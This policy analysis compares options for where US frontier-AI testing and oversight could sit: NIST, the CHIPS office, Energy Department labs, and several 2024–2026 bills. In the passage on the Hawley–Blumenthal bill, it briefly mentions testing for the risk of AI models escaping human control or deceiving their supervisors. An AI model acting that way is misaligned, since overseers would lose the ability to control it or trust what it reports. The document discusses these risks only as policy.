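In a 2023 report on NIST's capital facility needs, the National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that most research buildings on the agency's Maryland and Colorado campuses were in poor condition or worse, with more than $800 million in deferred maintenance. Leaks, power failures and unstable temperatures had ruined experiments and damaged equipment, and researchers estimated that they lost 10 to 40 percent of their productive time to workarounds. The Academies recommended spending $420 million to $550 million a year for at least 12 years.

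Congress has provided far less than the Academies estimate NIST needs. NIST got $128 million for its own buildings in 2026, and the 2027 request is $87.8 million. Of that, $53.8 million covers the yearly cost of operating them, which leaves about $34 million for projects. Gates and Szakal list $7.7 million for heating and cooling, $5.5 million for elevators, $5.5 million for emergency repairs and $4 million for roofs and outer walls. The low end of the Academies' range is almost five times the full 2027 request.

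The neglect can disrupt even NIST's most basic services, such as timekeeping. In December 2025 a windstorm cut power to the Colorado campus, a backup generator failed, and the time signal NIST distributes from its clocks there drifted by a few millionths of a second. The drift made no difference to most users.

Bad buildings hinder AI work less than they hinder measuring the kilogram, because the center can rent computing power and already has a base in the San Francisco area. They matter more for classified testing, which needs secure rooms and networks, and would matter a great deal if NIST tried to house a training cluster. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips would draw well over 100 megawatts, so Commerce would have to build a new site or pay someone else to run one. Repairs would also compete with an AI program for the same appropriations. It would be odd to spend billions on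 a model at an agency that cannot maintain its roofs, though Congress could reasonably decide to pay for both.

### How NIST came to award $30 billion

The CHIPS Act of August 2022 gave Commerce $50 billion to strengthen the American semiconductor industry, with $39 billion for companies that built or expanded factories and $11 billion for research. The department put the program inside NIST, although the agency had no recent experience that had prepared it to negotiate with the world's largest chipmakers.

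The department created a new office to do the negotiating and, instead of using NIST's physicists, hired people from investment firms, consulting companies, the chip industry and other parts of government. Congress allowed it to spend about 2 percent of the money on running the program, which gave the new office a far larger budget than the AI center has ever had. In fiscal 2025 the equivalent of 229 full-time employees worked on the factory awards, at an administrative cost of $93.7 million, according to NIST. They legally committed $29.9 billion that year, or about $130 million per employee.

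The office began accepting applications in early 2023 and announced its first preliminary agreement that December, but it did not complete its first final award until September 2024, more than two years after the act became law. It then moved very quickly, completing most of its largest awards between the start of fiscal 2025 that October and President Biden's departure in January. These included $6.6 billion for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

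Companies receive the committed money in stages, after they finish parts of a building or install equipment. Intel won an award of up to $7.9 billion in November 2024 and had received $2.2 billion by the following August. Paying in stages protects taxpayers if a project fails. It probably suits factories better than it would suit AI research, since an inspector can see whether a building is finished.

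### What happened to the office in 2025

President Trump called the CHIPS Act "horrible" in a speech to Congress in March 2025 and asked legislators to get rid of it. Congress kept the law, but most of the probationary employees NIST fired that month worked in the CHIPS offices. At the end of March, Trump created the United States Investment Accelerator at Commerce, put it in charge of the factory program and told it to negotiate better deals than Biden had.

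In August the department put grants that it had awarded Intel but not yet paid toward the price of a government stake in the company. It also moved to take back $7.4 billion from Natcast, a nonprofit that the Biden administration had set up to run a national semiconductor research center. It argued that the administration had created Natcast unlawfully. The research center lost its operator just as its main work was beginning.

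NIST obligated only $60 million for the national research center in fiscal 2025, and pushed $4 billion into its plans for 2026 and $2.8 billion into its plans for 2027. The whole CHIPS workforce was due to fall from 505 full-time-equivalent employees in 2025 to 309 in 2026 and 207 in 2027. Some of that decline is natural, since the factory program needs fewer negotiators once it has made most of its awards. It is harder to explain in the research program, which had most of its spending ahead of it.

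The CHIPS program shows that Commerce can build a large, capable office at NIST within about two years if Congress provides the money and freedom to hire. It also shows that a new administration can change the terms halfway through. A chip factory can survive such a change because its owner has its own money and customers, but a government training program whose director, contractor and purpose all changed in one year would probably lose its staff to industry and fall behind.

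### Paying builders and being one

The larger limit on the comparison is that the CHIPS office never had to know how to make a chip. TSMC and Intel designed their factories, hired their engineers and bore most of the cost. The office had the difficult job of an investor, which was to judge whether a plan was credible and how small a subsidy would persuade the company to go ahead.

A frontier program on the same pattern would pay a company to train a model for the government. Commerce would have to settle who owned the weights, who could use them and where the company kept them. It could release the money in stages as the model passed agreed tests. The center would be an obvious choice to run those tests, but it would then be testing a product that its own department had commissioned. Congress would also have to pass a new law, because the existing one funds semiconductors.

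It is also unclear what the government would gain from a subsidy. The CHIPS Act paid companies to build in the United States, which they would not otherwise have done because building in Asia was cheaper. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already build frontier models without grants. Public money would achieve more if it paid for work they neglect, such as a version of a model that runs on a secure government network, or research on how to control models, with results that everyone could use.

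Commerce could also try to build a model itself. The fuze program is some evidence that a standards agency can do urgent engineering, but industry manufactured the fuzes. Nothing NIST has done since the 1950s resembles a frontier training run in cost or speed.

### The Energy Department's laboratories

The Energy Department is much better equipped than Commerce to build a frontier program. It owns 17 national laboratories, several of which run some of the world's fastest computers, and it has decades of experience guarding nuclear secrets. Universities and companies operate all but one of the laboratories under contract, so most of the staff are not civil servants, and the laboratories can pay scientists more than NIST can.

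In October 2025 the department announced plans with Nvidia and Oracle for a machine called Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, with 100,000 Blackwell chips. If each performed about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the machine ran at 40 percent of its full speed, it would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 13 days:

10²⁶ / (100,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.1 million seconds

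Argonne would have to interrupt its other users to do this, and even with good hardware it would lack the data and methods that companies keep secret. The laboratories have not produced a general model that competes with the companies' best, but they would start much closer to the frontier than NIST would.

The Department of Energy's main AI effort is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 and which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Its first-year cohort contains 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported in July that the pledge came as overall federal research funding was set to decline in 2027.

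Most of this work uses AI rather than advancing general frontier models. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that companies including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were putting $2.4 billion of resources into the mission's consortium. That is 240 times the AI center's annual budget, although credits probably cost a company less to provide than their stated value. Even the department with the best computers has chosen to get frontier models from the companies that make them.

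NIST joined Genesis in August 2026 as a partner with a fairly narrow role. It signed an agreement with the Energy Department's Office of Science to collaborate on quantum science, biotechnology and materials design, according to *NIST, DOE Office of Science Sign MOU to Advance AI Efforts* (Bennet, 2026). NIST will run two of its efforts through the centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure that it operates with MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. One of them is supposed to speed up the use of AI in American factories. This work suits an agency that knows how to measure materials and check data, but it does not make NIST a frontier developer.

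If Congress wanted a public frontier model, it would therefore do better to put the builders at an Energy Department laboratory and leave NIST to examine the model. The builders would have computers, secure sites and better pay, and the examiners would work for a different department. Any agency would find it hard to report that the government's own model had failed, so NIST would still need enough money and authority to do so.

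### Two bills that would make testing compulsory

More money and better facilities would not give Commerce the power to require developers to cooperate. Legislators have proposed giving that power to Commerce and to the Energy Department.

In December 2024 Republican Senator Mitt Romney introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act with Republican Jerry Moran, Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and independent Angus King. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office at Commerce, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary. The office would have reviewed the most powerful models' safeguards against misuse for biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear attacks, and could have stopped a company from deploying a model whose safeguards were inadequate. Sellers of advanced chips and owners of large data centers would also have had to report to the office.

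Romney's bill would have turned part of Commerce into a regulator. The new office would have been outside NIST, so NIST's scientists could have kept their reputation for neutrality, but it would still have answered to the Secretary who promotes AI exports. The bill never got a vote. That Congress ended about two weeks after Romney introduced it, and he retired at the same time.

In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would put testing in the Energy Department. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in the testing before deploying them. The department could demand a model's code, training data and weights, and a company that deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The tests would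 cover the risks of models escaping human control or deceiving their supervisors, which Lutnick had dropped from the center's duties three months earlier.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require companies to submit to testing but leave Congress to decide later which results should block a release. Within about a year, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system, which could include licensing. That order makes sense because Congress would first learn what the tests could measure. Until then, a developer whose model did badly could probably still deploy it if the developer had given the department everything it requested.

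The Energy Department would be a stronger examiner than the center in most respects. It already tests models for nuclear risks and could run the largest models on its own computers. But it would have conflicts of interest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are contributing tools and computing to Genesis, so the department would be judging companies that supply its most prominent AI program. It also wants its scientists to use more AI. The Atomic Energy Commission, one of its predecessors, had trouble publishing bad news about a technology it was promoting.

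### The House Science Committee's bill

Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to write the center into law is much milder and has made more progress. It would keep the center at NIST but rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte introduced the bill on June 18, 2026, and the House Science Committee unanimously advanced it a week later. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and two Democratic cosponsors.

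The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), as Obernolte introduced it, would give the center's director no regulatory or enforcement power. Developers would sign voluntary agreements for classified and unclassified tests, and no government could use what a company tells the center to regulate that company. This would give AI developers the protection that power companies already have, but if the center learned of a serious danger in confidence, it might have little information that a regulator could use.

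The bill's rules on publication are weak. The director "may" publish an evaluation but doesn't have to, and needs the developer's consent to disclose information the developer provided. A report on an unreleased American model would almost always contain such information. Companies could therefore block publication of much of what the public most needs to know, and the center would have a legal reason to stay silent, as it mostly has since 2024.

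In other respects the bill would strengthen the center. The Secretary could no longer abolish it without going to Congress. The White House would have to include the center's director in any process on AI policy, and the director could send findings straight to the National Security Council. Within 180 days the center would have to publish a definition of the frontier systems it covers, whereas the threshold in Executive Order 14409 is classified. These provisions would help a good director, but a president could still ignore him or her.

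The center could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules and pay them as much as the vice president, a little under $300,000 compared with $169,279. Roll Call reported that Obernolte proposed removing the limit of 15 but withdrew the amendment because he did not yet know the right number.

The bill authorizes $20 million a year, less than the $27 million the administration requested for 2027. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, more than the $84 million that IFP thought the center needed to carry out the AI Action Plan. He withdrew that amendment too. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill.

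The section giving the center its new legal status would also expire five years after becoming law, even though it authorizes money for six fiscal years. An expiration date forces Congress to review a new office, and the need for testing may be very different by 2031. But the expiration would make the center's future uncertain again just as its first long-term staff became experienced.

The Secretary may, but need not, study whether to move the center to another Commerce agency or make it a separate agency within Commerce. The study would not cover moving it to another department. A separate agency would have its own budget and a head equal in rank to the director of NIST, and it would no longer compete with NIST building repairs for money. But it would lose the scientific tradition that makes outsiders inclined to believe NIST, and its head would be closer to the Secretary. Moving the center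 to BIS would put its testers beside investigators with enforcement powers, but companies might then tell the testers only what they were required to.

### Auditors and a duty of care

In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also released a broader discussion draft that would put the center into law, override many state AI laws and add safety provisions for frontier models, according to Roll Call.

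In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with five cosponsors, including Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that grow with the size of the developer and include audits, risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. According to Cybersecurity Dive, large developers would have to publish plans for managing their models' risks and hire independent auditors to check their compliance. The center would have the new job of licensing the auditors and receiving their reports.

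Licensing auditors would let the center oversee more without hiring hundreds of employees, because the auditors would do most of the work and companies would pay for it. However, an auditor that wants its client to hire it again has a reason to be lenient. The center could revoke a bad auditor's license, but only if it had enough experts to repeat some audits, and $20 million a year would not pay for many experts.

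By September some senators were debating whether to give the Secretary of Commerce stronger powers, including the power to demand proof that developers were meeting a "duty of care" by taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to a Senate aide and a lobbyist cited in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models and that their draft would override state AI laws.

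| Proposal | Where the power would sit | What the government could compel | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romney and others, 2024 | New office at Commerce | Review before deployment, with power to stop it | Introduced; expired January 2025 |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Energy Department | Testing, and access to code, data and weights | Introduced |
| House Science bill, 2026 | Center at NIST | Nothing | Passed committee in June |
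| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Center at NIST, for licensing auditors | Published risk plans, audits by licensed firms, and incident reports | Introduced |
| Senate talks, 2026 | Secretary of Commerce, for the duty of care | Proof of reasonable care, possibly a halt to release | Negotiation |

The proposals with the strongest mandatory requirements have made the least progress, partly because a voluntary center draws little opposition and partly because senators had not agreed on what should happen to state laws. A bill that overrode state rules but left the center to rely on voluntary agreements would subject developers to less oversight than they face now. Overriding state rules would be much easier to defend if the same law let a federal agency require tests and publish the results.

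The Secretary of Commerce would need technical help to judge whether care was "reasonable", most likely from the center. A finding by NIST could then lead to a legal order against a company, as the bureau's battery tests once led to action by the Post Office. Senators could reduce the pressure on the testers by requiring them to publish their findings before the Secretary decided, so that he could not quietly ask for different ones.

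The 2025 and 2026 bills will expire on January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless they pass first. Sponsors who return can reintroduce them, but even Obernolte's bill would need a new committee vote.
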